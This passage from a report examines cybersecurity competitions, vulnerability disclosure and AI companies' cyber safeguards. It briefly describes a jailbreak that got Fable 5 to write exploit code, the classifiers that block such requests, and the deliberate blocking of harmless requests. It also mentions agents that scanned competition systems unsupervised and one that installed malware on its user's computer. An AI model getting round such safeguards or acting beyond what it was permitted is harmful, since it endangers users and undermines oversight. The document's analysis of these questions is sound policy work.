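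Pike's argument is plausible, but it rests on the opinions of people who had done well in the profession and were attending events where speakers promoted mutual support and competitions. Pike acknowledged this possible influence but didn't think it was a problem. More seriously, he did not follow any students to see whether those with better company behaved better. A university could use Trabelsi's method to test this by giving some of its classes the kind of group Pike describes, teaching every class the same attacks, and comparing how many attacks later came from each class's laptops.

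## What do hacking competitions permit, and how has AI changed them?

Pike's interviewees recommended competitions to keep students within the law. Almost anyone can enter one. For example, a thirteen-year-old with a parent's consent can spend ten days breaking into computers in picoCTF, a large annual contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers can allow this because they set up the computers themselves.

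### The main formats

Most capture-the-flag competitions consist of separate puzzles, a format called Jeopardy after the American quiz show. Each puzzle hides a piece of text, the flag, and a team scores by finding and submitting it. Players might break badly designed encryption or exploit a memory error to take over a program. Some puzzles involve no attack, and players instead use recorded network traffic to work out what an intruder did.

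In an attack-and-defence contest, each team runs a copy of the same vulnerable service on its own server. Teams steal flags from each other's servers while they repair their own, as Debono (2026) explains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*. The score also depends on whether the service keeps running, so a team can't protect itself by switching its server off.

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC), where Campbell and colleagues collected the student requests that AI models often refused, students only defend. Teams of up to eight take over a fictional company's network, keep it running while a red team of professionals attacks it, and handle requests from the company's managers. In the 2026 northeastern round, according to NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), running the services and completing business tasks were each worth half of the available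 points, and the red team could take away up to half of the total. A team could win some points back by reporting an attack accurately. NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025) immediately disqualify any team that attacks a system outside its own network, so students can't strike back at the red team.

### Strict about targets, relaxed about players

picoCTF's *Competition Rules*, in their 2025 version, put no limit on the tools or resources that players may use. Players may not attack the scoring server, other teams, or any machine that the organisers haven't explicitly designated as a target. They may not get help from people outside the team or share answers before the contest ends. Winners may have to write out their solutions before they receive a prize, and if the university disqualifies a pupil, it may tell the pupil's school. The 2026 contest, according to picoCTF, was again open to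 anyone aged 13 or over.

Professionals play under similar rules. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, OWASP, a software security non-profit, ran a contest to find and repair flaws in six deliberately vulnerable applications. OWASP's *The Fine Print* limited contestants to those six applications. They were not allowed to attack the scoring system, the leaderboard or each other's copies of the code, and anyone who found a bug in the scoring was supposed to report it.

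These rules serve the same purpose as the scope of a penetration test. They have to be more precise in attack-and-defence contests, because the players are attacking each other. RabaCTF lets teams attack the machines it provides to their opponents but not the opponents' own computers. In a student contest run by the US research organisation MITRE, teams build secure devices and then attack each other's. They may attack only the designated devices, and only during the attack phase.

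Organisers ask little about who the players are. They check age, enrolment and residence, mostly to decide who can compete in a category or win a prize. picoCTF doesn't ask for a professional record or a reason for wanting to learn. Organisers also restrict content very little. A player may need to write a working exploit, which an AI company might hesitate to help a stranger do.

After the contest, players usually publish their solutions, known as write-ups. picoCTF allows this as soon as the competition is over, while Fluid Attacks' *Terms of engagement*, for a contest run by a security company, requires players to wait another 72 hours, to protect the contest rather than the public. Exceptions include Uzbekistan's selection round for the 2026 ICO, an international cybersecurity olympiad, where players needed the organisers' permission to share answers even afterwards. Other contests leave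 their puzzles available. For example, pwn.college's *UMassCTF 2026* archive lets people practise on puzzles from that year's contest at the University of Massachusetts.

Many players learn from write-ups. Debono describes a cycle in which a beginner tries a puzzle, fails, reads how someone else solved it, and eventually writes solutions for others.

### What organisers assume about transfer

Publishing the solution to a competition puzzle is safe if it works only on that puzzle. Hospitals don't run the faulty program that a student wrote for a contest, so nobody has to repair anything before the solution comes out. Organisers also present competitions as preparation for security work, which means they expect the underlying skills to be useful on real systems. Working out a solution can teach those skills even if the solution itself is useless elsewhere.

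The step from puzzles to real systems may be large. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the penetration testing firm Include Security, points out that a puzzle has one flag and usually an intended path to it, while a tester has to search a vast system for many possible faults. A player also knows that the puzzle has a solution. However, puzzle writers often model their puzzles on real bugs, and Trabelsi's logs suggest that students try classroom attacks on other networks. Organisers prevent harm during a contest by controlling the target, but afterwards they rely on the players' restraint and on the time it takes to become skilled.

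An AI company has less control over the target than competition organizers do. When a user asks for help with a puzzle, the model may see only a file or an address, and it can't always tell whether the target belongs to a competition. If the model solves the puzzle, the user also doesn't need to spend time learning.

### What happened at picoCTF

Solving a puzzle used to be decent evidence that the player understood the flaw, but now the player may have just pasted the puzzle into an AI chatbot. To check whether someone has learned to solve such puzzles, a teacher would need to give them a new one without AI, or at least ask them to explain what they did.

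In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined logs from picoCTF's annual competitions from 2021 to 2026. They work at CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs the contest, which had 14,286 participants in 2026. The logs don't record who used AI, so the team looked at how often and how quickly players solved puzzles rated hard.

From 2021 to 2025, the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth solved between 71% and 92% of the hard puzzles each year, but in 2026 they solved all of them. The top fifty teams finished with identical scores that year, so only speed separated them. The median time before anyone solved a hard puzzle fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to five minutes in 2026. Nearly half of the newcomers who took an active part in 2026 solved at least one hard puzzle, compared with 20% to 26% in 2021, 2023 and 2024.

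Kearns and colleagues considered other explanations, and they say the puzzles were as difficult as before. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solutions from weaker teams, but the fast solutions in 2026 began as soon as the contest opened. AI is the most likely cause of such an abrupt change, especially since agents had already been competitive with strong human teams in a Hack The Box contest in April 2025.

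The evidence about learning is weaker. Among players who returned in 2022, before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later players may have relied on AI without developing the skill themselves.

But a player's percentile can fall even when they learn a great deal. If thousands of newcomers arrive with capable AI models, a returning player has to improve much faster to keep the same position. The later group was also larger, with 3,824 players instead of 800, and probably less specialised. 2022 was an odd year for comparison because the organisers had added more puzzles for beginners. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger field and the different mix of players explain part of the gap, but they don't estimate how much. The logs show that the contest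 has become a poor measure of skill at the top, but that doesn't mean players are learning less.

Some players clearly didn't check what their AI was doing. In 2026 a number of them contacted CyLab after their agents submitted made-up flags from websites that claimed to have the answers. Some wanted to contest their disqualification, and others asked CyLab to get the false answers taken down. The logs also recorded automated scanning of the competition's systems. This is a problem for contests that rely on players to attack only permitted targets, because a player who doesn't supervise an agent may not know what it has attacked.

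### Contests that require AI

CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event with contests in several regions, has a competition in which teams must use AI and submit a record of how they used it. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao et al., 2026) covers the 2025 edition, which had three tracks. Beginners were given live demonstrations and had five weeks for five puzzles that the organisers knew ChatGPT could solve. Teams in the standard track had ten days for sixteen puzzles. Experts had three months to build agents that could attempt fifty puzzles on their own.

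Teams had to submit their conversations with the model, or a log of the agent's actions, along with any flags. The judges gave no credit for a correct flag if they couldn't trace how the team had obtained it. One team's script did all the right mathematics for an encryption puzzle but then printed a flag that somebody had typed into the code. The judges rejected it because they couldn't tell where the flag had come from.

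In the standard track, the 17 teams that directed a model step by step solved 2.7 puzzles on average. Only two teams left the work to an agent, averaging 5.5, and only three combined the two methods, averaging 7.7. Xi and colleagues warn that the teams using agents may have had more experience, so the results can't show that giving AI more freedom caused the higher scores.

The conversations are more informative about learning. Xi and colleagues had an AI model classify 48 of them, and two human reviewers agreed with its labels on 12 of the 15 they checked. In 29 of the 48 (60%), the AI led the problem-solving and the participant mostly asked for the next step or the whole answer. These conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. In seven others, the participant and the AI reasoned together more equally, over about ten rounds.

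This suggests that many participants weren't practising much, although a short conversation might also mean the puzzle was easy for the model. Xi and colleagues did not test what participants knew before or after the contest, but they plan to in future work.

### One beginner with an agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) gives a more hopeful account, but it concerns a single beginner, an undergraduate at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria who was also one of the paper's two authors. She had about six years' experience running and engineering computer systems but had never entered a CTF. Over almost a year, she used an open-source agent framework called CAI to attempt puzzles, including five from an Austrian national competition. For comparison, she and her co-author surveyed 29 people who had tried the national puzzles.

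She solved four of the five puzzles. She was faster than the survey average on two of them, but another took her seven hours, compared with an average of under two. This was partly because the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She did not solve the fifth after ten hours and twenty attempts. The averages are rough because as few as four people answered the survey questions about some puzzles.

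The student said that the agent helped her mainly by showing her where to start. Competitions had seemed to be for an elite, and she had found them overwhelming without a method. After using the agent, she reported that she could do beginner-level tasks on her own. She also noticed that she relied on it more when she got stuck, and worried that she would learn less if she followed its suggestions uncritically.

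Nobody tested how well she could do without the agent, and her earlier career makes her unlike a typical beginner. The agent mostly used Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, which often needed her help. A current model might solve the same puzzles without her help, leaving her no reason to understand them.

### How organisers treat AI now

Organisers disagree about how to handle AI, but the 2026 rules mostly concern fairness, enjoyment and learning rather than keeping attack skills from the wrong people. OWASP encouraged contestants to use AI to find and repair flaws. The University of California, Santa Barbara's iCTF went further and added puzzles that required students to build agents.

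UMassCTF (2026) split its contest into two divisions with the same puzzles. The "Old Fashioned" division allowed chatbots for questions and debugging but banned agents that solve a puzzle with no meaningful human involvement. The organisers rejected monitoring software as too invasive and relied on players' honesty. They offered no prizes in that division so that players would have little reason to cheat.

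LakeCTF, at the Swiss university EPFL, banned all use of generative AI, even for completing lines of code. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* argues that beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers can get an answer from ChatGPT, and that puzzle authors don't want to write for machines. It also says the organisers won't enforce the ban. Players use their own computers and could run a model without anyone knowing. EPFL (2026) reports that players at the final welcomed the ban, though people who chose to attend were likely to be sympathetic. Uzbekistan's selection round was stricter, prohibiting AI even for translating a question or explaining a command.

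Not all players want a ban. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax summarises feedback from Ph0wn, another 2026 contest, where 80% of respondents held no grudge against AI. Debono, whose security company OtterSec has put up $100,000 for new kinds of contest, also thinks a ban is wrong. He wants puzzles that measure how well a team uses a flaw, so that human decisions still affect the result. In one he wrote, teams took apart a shooting game and built bots to play it against each other.

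Defence-only contests may leave more for people to do. In April 2026, Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 AI agents in the final of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where it finished seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Students from Dakota State University won. Models have improved considerably since then, so the students' advantage may not last. The professionals on the red team also used agents, and one man's agent unexpectedly started installing malware on his own computer.

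CyLab is keeping picoCTF's worldwide scoreboard but giving it less weight as a sign of learning. It is developing puzzles that require players to explain their method and its limits, and classroom contests where students can see how their classmates work and agree on when to use AI.

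## When do security researchers publish exploit code?

An exploit for a real product, unlike the solution to a competition puzzle, may work on every copy that its owners haven't updated. Researchers who find a flaw in such a product therefore have to decide whom to tell, how long to wait, and whether to release working code.

### Full disclosure, coordination or silence

Supporters of full disclosure publish all the details of a flaw immediately, often including an exploit. They argue that a software maker can ignore a private report for as long as it likes, but not one that its customers have read. Publishing also lets users protect themselves before a fix exists, for example by switching off the faulty feature. And some attackers may already know about the flaw. When CERT/CC announced that it would wait 45 days before publishing, Government Technology quoted one critic, Alan Paller, as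 saying "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

Supporters of coordinated disclosure keep a flaw private at first because most users can't repair software themselves, so an early announcement may help attackers more than it helps users. But as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* points out, makers aren't the only ones who can find flaws in their products. Someone else may find the same flaw, so secrecy needs a time limit.

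Some people would rather never publish. Their best reason is that attackers use very few flaws. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers nearly 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020 and reports signs of real attacks on only 3.7% of them. If nobody else knows about a flaw, announcing it creates a new danger, while the maker can fix it quietly in a routine update.

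Keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect users if attackers find it on their own. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before they were disclosed. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the victims had no warning. But the study also supports secrecy, because the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times once the flaws became public.

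### How long researchers wait

CERT/CC has had a 45-day deadline for publishing vulnerabilities since 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards each report to the affected vendors as soon as it can and publishes after 45 days even if there is no patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

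During those 45 days, CERT/CC shares the information with people it trusts to help, including other vendors, outside experts and operators of at-risk critical infrastructure. It then publishes a Vulnerability Note, which normally credits the finder and can include a statement from a vendor who disagrees. CERT/CC thinks a 45-day deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter one wouldn't help much. It also argues that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public to force vendors to act.

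Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, has been more generous. Its *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If they met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, for example, the team published on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published anyway, although it could allow another 14 days for a patch that was nearly ready.

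On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Vendors can ask for earlier publication, and the team may publish early if somebody else already has. A separate Google policy, which has set a seven-day deadline, covers flaws that attackers are using. Project Zero will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

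Since July 2025, Project Zero has published the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). Willis (2025) explained that the early notice was meant to help with delays between companies. For instance, the maker of an image library may have a fix long before the phone makers that use the library deliver it to their customers. The early notice contains no technical details. Those come out with the full report, which usually includes a proof of concept.

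Many vendors will have to speed up. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) listed fix times for 57 flaws reported that year, as of 3 November. Vendors fixed 54 of them within 90 days, 36 within 60 and 19 within 30. FreeType, an open-source project for displaying fonts, fixed one flaw on the day it received the report, while Samsung usually took more than 70 days. Another six flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Some vendors can probably go faster than these figures suggest, because the deadline gave them little reason to finish in 30 days.

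Other researchers set different limits. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, gives vendors 120 days before disclosing a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. But its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* counts any published patch as public disclosure, so a vendor can't quietly release a fix and expect VulnCheck to keep the flaw secret.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

Many researchers publish exploit code on GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft. In March 2021 this led to a dispute about what a host should allow.

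In early March 2021, Microsoft disclosed a group of flaws in Exchange, its email server, that became known as ProxyLogon. Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already using them to break into servers around the world. Microsoft released patches, and a week later a researcher worked out from the patches how to exploit the flaws and uploaded a proof of concept to GitHub. Microsoft's security team removed it six hours later, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021).

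Microsoft wanted to protect customers who hadn't yet installed the patches, but the removal caused an outcry among security researchers, who pointed out that people had had time to copy the code and that it was still available on another site. Microsoft also had a conflict of interest, because the exploit attacked its product. GitHub later let the researcher and others upload the code again.

In April, GitHub's chief security officer proposed clearer rules in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021). Under the proposal, GitHub would ban actively harmful content but welcome "at-rest" code that supports research. It also wanted to be able to restrict legitimate research code that attackers were abusing. One critic asked what would happen to Metasploit, a popular testing tool that criminals also use. John Jackson, a security engineer, told The Record that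 researchers need malware and exploits, and that he hoped GitHub would not "become the Github police".

In June 2021, GitHub adopted a revised policy that explicitly permitted dual-use projects and let users appeal if GitHub restricted their code. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* acknowledged that people could read the earlier wording as hostile to such projects.

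GitHub's current policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*, still allows people to post exploits and malware for research, and GitHub assumes that they mean well. The policy bans using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", such as damaged systems or lost data. A researcher may therefore post a working exploit and explain how it works, but no one may use GitHub to deliver malware to victims or to control infected computers.

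GitHub decides whether to restrict exploit code mainly by how people are using the site, so it can allow code at first and restrict the same code later. If attackers in a very large campaign start fetching a research exploit directly from GitHub, the company may restrict it even though its author did nothing wrong. It usually requires people to log in to see the code, and deletes it only as a last resort. It tries to keep restrictions temporary and to contact the author. GitHub recommends, but doesn't require, that authors add a warning and a contact address to dangerous code.

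Under these rules, GitHub would probably leave the Exchange exploit online unless attackers were downloading it from GitHub during their attacks. GitHub can apply this rule because it can see when thousands of machines start downloading a file. A company whose AI model writes an exploit in a chat usually can't see where the user runs it.

Export controls also allow some disclosure. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export rules, has covered certain tools for breaking into computers since 2013. Researchers objected that the controls could stop them from reporting a flaw to a foreign company. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

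### Does publication speed up patches or attacks?

Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164 of them. The median exploit came out after two days, but the average was 91 days because some took much longer. People who publish exploits therefore often leave users almost no time to install a patch.

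Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which vulnerabilities to repair first, commissioned research on what happens when exploit code comes out before a patch. Its report *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) examined 473 exploited vulnerabilities and reported that early release gave attackers an average advantage of 47 days. A later analysis, with more data and a longer history of vulnerabilities, raised the figure to 98 days. It also used repair records from nearly 500 organisations, which took an average of 63 days to repair flaws whose exploits came first, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Kenna Security concluded that early release harms defenders.

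However, these repair times show how quickly organisations installed patches, not how quickly vendors wrote them. Researchers who publish early mainly hope to influence the vendors. The evidence that deadlines work on vendors is encouraging but limited. According to Security Magazine, Project Zero said at the start of 2020 that vendors had met its 90-day deadline for fixing flaws in 97.7% of cases. Few researchers have Google's backing, though, and threatening to publish in 90 days is different from publishing an exploit without warning.

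It is also hard to tell whether exploit code causes attacks, because serious flaws attract both. If a flaw lets anyone take over a popular email server, researchers and criminals will probably both write exploits for it quickly, even if neither group copies the other. Householder and colleagues found that more severe flaws were slightly more likely to get public exploits. In Kenna Security's data, attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public exploit code and under 3% of those without, but some of this gap must reflect which flaws people choose to write exploits for. Researchers may also publish because attacks have already begun, as they had with Exchange. Kenna Security says it ruled out the other explanations for its 98 days, but the ones it set out to test, faster repair and faster detection, don't address this problem.

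Errors in the data can make the link between publication and attacks look even stronger. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to work out how long attackers had used each flaw before a patch came out. In their first attempt, 40% of the supposed start dates for attacks were actually the dates when somebody had published exploit code. Anyone who used that data to compare publication with attacks would often have been comparing an event with itself. Correcting the mistake reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Even after further corrections, only 15.7% of the 3,758 exploited flaws had a dated record of a patch, and most attack dates were only the dates when a catalogue had listed the flaw.

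Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, avoided some of these problems by collecting their own data on attacks. For two years they ran about 300 servers at a time in Amazon's cloud, moved them constantly between addresses, and recorded what strangers sent them. They identified attacks on 63 newly published flaws, some very soon after the announcement. By one measure, coordinated disclosure worked only 56% of the time. But filters that recognise known attacks would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic. Pauley and colleagues therefore want researchers to tell the filters' makers about a flaw before telling the public, since a filter is quicker to update than the software it protects.

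The newest evidence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that 13 of these companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese companies without access. The number of their flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds, compared with 26 other large companies outside China. But the number of flaws that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

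This suggests that attackers don't use every exploit they are given. They may lack the time or already have better ones. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks, but the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise. The companies were also mostly disclosing flaws in their own products, so they could prepare a fix before the announcement. Mosk's results are therefore compatible with Kenna Security's, and the case against releasing an exploit is much stronger before a patch exists than afterwards.

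### Has AI made 90 days too long?

Waiting 90 days makes sense if others are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Waiting another 30 days after a patch makes sense if attackers need time to work out what the patch fixed. Silvanovich argues that AI has undermined both assumptions. Other people, including criminals, are now more likely to find the same flaw, and attackers can learn the details from a patch almost immediately. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over each one.

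An agreement to keep a flaw secret can also collapse quickly. In May 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux, a widely used operating system, to keep two serious flaws private for five days. Within hours, someone else published an exploit for one of them. After consulting the distributors, Kim released his own exploit, although no distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft reported limited attacks within a day.

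Some open-source maintainers have considered giving up secrecy altogether. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote that his teams' procedures were "bursting at the seams". They were handling so many private reports that details were leaking by accident, and developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services for help with repairs. Making reports public on arrival would allow many more volunteers to help, and little would be lost if other people were finding the same flaws with the same AI.

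Stanley's colleagues gave him several reasons to keep things as they were. Some AI companies promise in their contracts not to learn from what customers type. New information takes about six months to get into a public model, longer than his projects' 90-day limit. And AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find a flaw with one only means that anyone with enough time and money could find it. The last argument is weaker now, because models have become much better at finding flaws since April. Stanley did not abandon secrecy, but he still tells his colleagues to avoid it unless it's necessary. He also agreed with another participant, Lucas Holt, that people who use AI to find a flaw and then disclose it publicly should at least use AI to suggest a patch.

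When Project Zero consulted vendors, they warned that cutting the deadline immediately would give attackers the details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. They also warned that vendors might fix Project Zero's discoveries before more dangerous flaws, simply because Project Zero's had a deadline, and that some might decide they could never meet the shorter deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that delay still has some benefit, so the team is shortening the deadline in steps. But the team refused to set longer deadlines for less severe flaws, because severity affects how much damage an attacker can do, not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw.

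Companies with Mythos Preview may be finding flaws much faster than they can repair them. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 additional disclosures a month. But Mosk also found that companies with the model took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported, even though they were disclosing many more.

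The case for dropping the extra 30 days is therefore stronger than the case for a 30-day deadline. Once a patch is public, a capable attacker can study it to find the flaw, so withholding the details mostly keeps them from defenders. Before there is a patch, secrecy protects users from any attacker who hasn't found the flaw, and publishing on day 30 removes that protection if the vendor hasn't released a fix.

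## What do AI companies allow, block and reserve for verified users?

Unlike GitHub, which can restrict a published exploit if attackers start downloading it, an AI company has to decide before the exploit exists, usually within seconds and often for someone it knows only by an email address. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google settled on broadly similar rules. All three companies help everyone write safer code, block much of the attack work requested from their public models, and allow some of it for verified users. The details differ considerably, and an independent researcher can get far more help from one company than from another.

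### Four ways to limit a model

A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help stealing passwords. The refusals become part of the model, so they apply wherever it runs. However, people can sometimes get past the training with a jailbreak, an unusual prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards.

If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can also filter requests and answers with a classifier. Anthropic does this for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes two stages. The first screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision about anything the first stage flags. A filter is easier to change than the model, and the company can relax it for one customer but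 keep it for everyone else.

Verified access is based on checking users, which helps the company decide which filters to relax, or which models to offer, for a particular account. The check doesn't alter the model.

The remaining method is to limit what the model learns, for example by removing material about attacks from its training data. The model is then less able to help someone who gets past its refusals. But it is also less able to help everyone else, including a hospital's own penetration testers, and checking their certificates doesn't restore the missing skill.

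### Anthropic's four categories

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has much stricter safeguards so that Anthropic can offer it to the public. Only a few trusted partners could use Mythos at first. After relaunching Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

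Prohibited use covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, is plainly criminal, or could do very serious harm. Examples include ransomware, sabotaging a water supply, copying stolen data to an attacker's computer, and tampering with logs to hide a break-in. The category also includes writing or debugging malware, so Aycock's students in Calgary could not have used Fable 5 for their coursework. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly do some of these things, such as checking whether an attack would slip past their antivirus software. It still blocks them because they are common in real attacks and can do a lot of damage.

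High-risk dual use includes most of what penetration testers do, such as breaking into systems, gaining higher privileges, moving from one machine to the next and writing exploits. It also includes bug bounties and security tests of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems. Anthropic expects to block such work on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

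Low-risk dual use tends to help defenders more than attackers. Examples include scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet, gathering public information about a network, and testing an encryption protocol for research. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

Benign use includes fixing known flaws, configuring firewalls, reading logs after an incident, taking malware apart to see how it works, and studying for a security certificate. Anthropic doesn't intend to block any of this and regards any blocks as probable mistakes. Some other misconduct, such as scams and cheating in games, falls outside the four categories, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of it.

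Anthropic considers a search for vulnerabilities low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the same flaw, and high-risk if they couldn't, because the result would then give an attacker something new. The rule depends on this uplift, so Anthropic can allow more searching as competing models improve.

Anthropic says it aims to block searches for the very complex flaws that normally only top experts can identify. This rule must be difficult to apply, since nobody knows exactly how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. Anthropic is stricter about exploits and blocks automated exploit writing, partly because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

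### The safety margin

Anthropic knowingly blocks many harmless requests on Fable 5. No classifier can perfectly separate dangerous requests from safe ones, and one that blocked only obviously dangerous requests would miss some that looked ordinary. Anthropic therefore also blocks requests that are probably fine but have a small chance of being harmful, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Because a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, an administrator who wants to scan her own company's website might be blocked.

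Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users but accepted the mistaken blocks so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow kind of behaviour, and if that behaviour lies within the margin, the user gains little that is dangerous. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had unlocked only borderline, routine defensive work and no abilities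 unique to its strongest model.

Even so, with the US government closely involved, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. It blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The change therefore mostly inconvenienced programmers, although they or an attacker could have used a weaker model to get everything the jailbreak revealed.

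When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. If the danger comes from what only the strongest model can do, this removes much of it while still giving the user some help. But the older model is more likely to miss what a defender with a difficult problem is looking for.

### Do the categories still apply to Fable 5.2?

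Anthropic wrote the list for Fable 5 and warned that it might change the classifiers as it learned how they worked in practice. The main boundary seems not to have changed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes one underlying model with stricter safeguards on the public version. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, and that Opus 4.8 still answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. So the four categories are probably still a good guide to what Fable refuses, at least for the riskier work.

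The treatment of safer requests has changed more. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the company's public models had safeguards that "block most cyber work". A month later, early tests across three Anthropic products found about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the requests it has stopped blocking were harmless, and the classifiers have become better at recognising them. But a drop in blocks doesn't show which requests now get through. Shrinking the safety margin would also reduce blocks, and would let through a few more of the harmful requests the margin is meant to catch.

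### The Cyber Verification Program

People whose work falls into the blocked categories can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Before October 2026, the original programme only reduced the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models, while a separate scheme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand the programme.

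Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into a programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, instead of Fable.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. It is the only tier open to individuals, including bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. They must also describe their security work, but they don't need a certificate or an employer. Anthropic aims to decide on applications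 within two days.

Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and each can give access to up to 75 people. A testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as CREST or CHECK accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and show a recent, redacted contract, test report or client reference.

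A company's own red team has to provide more documents. It needs proof that the company runs a serious security programme and evidence of the team's skill, such as a certificate, a conference talk or a past report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The target for a decision is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

Specialized Access is for authorized tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks. An organisation must show that it has permission to test this kind of system and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. The organisation can give access to no more than 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier. Running a power station isn't enough to qualify, because most of its defenders need only Defense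 Access.

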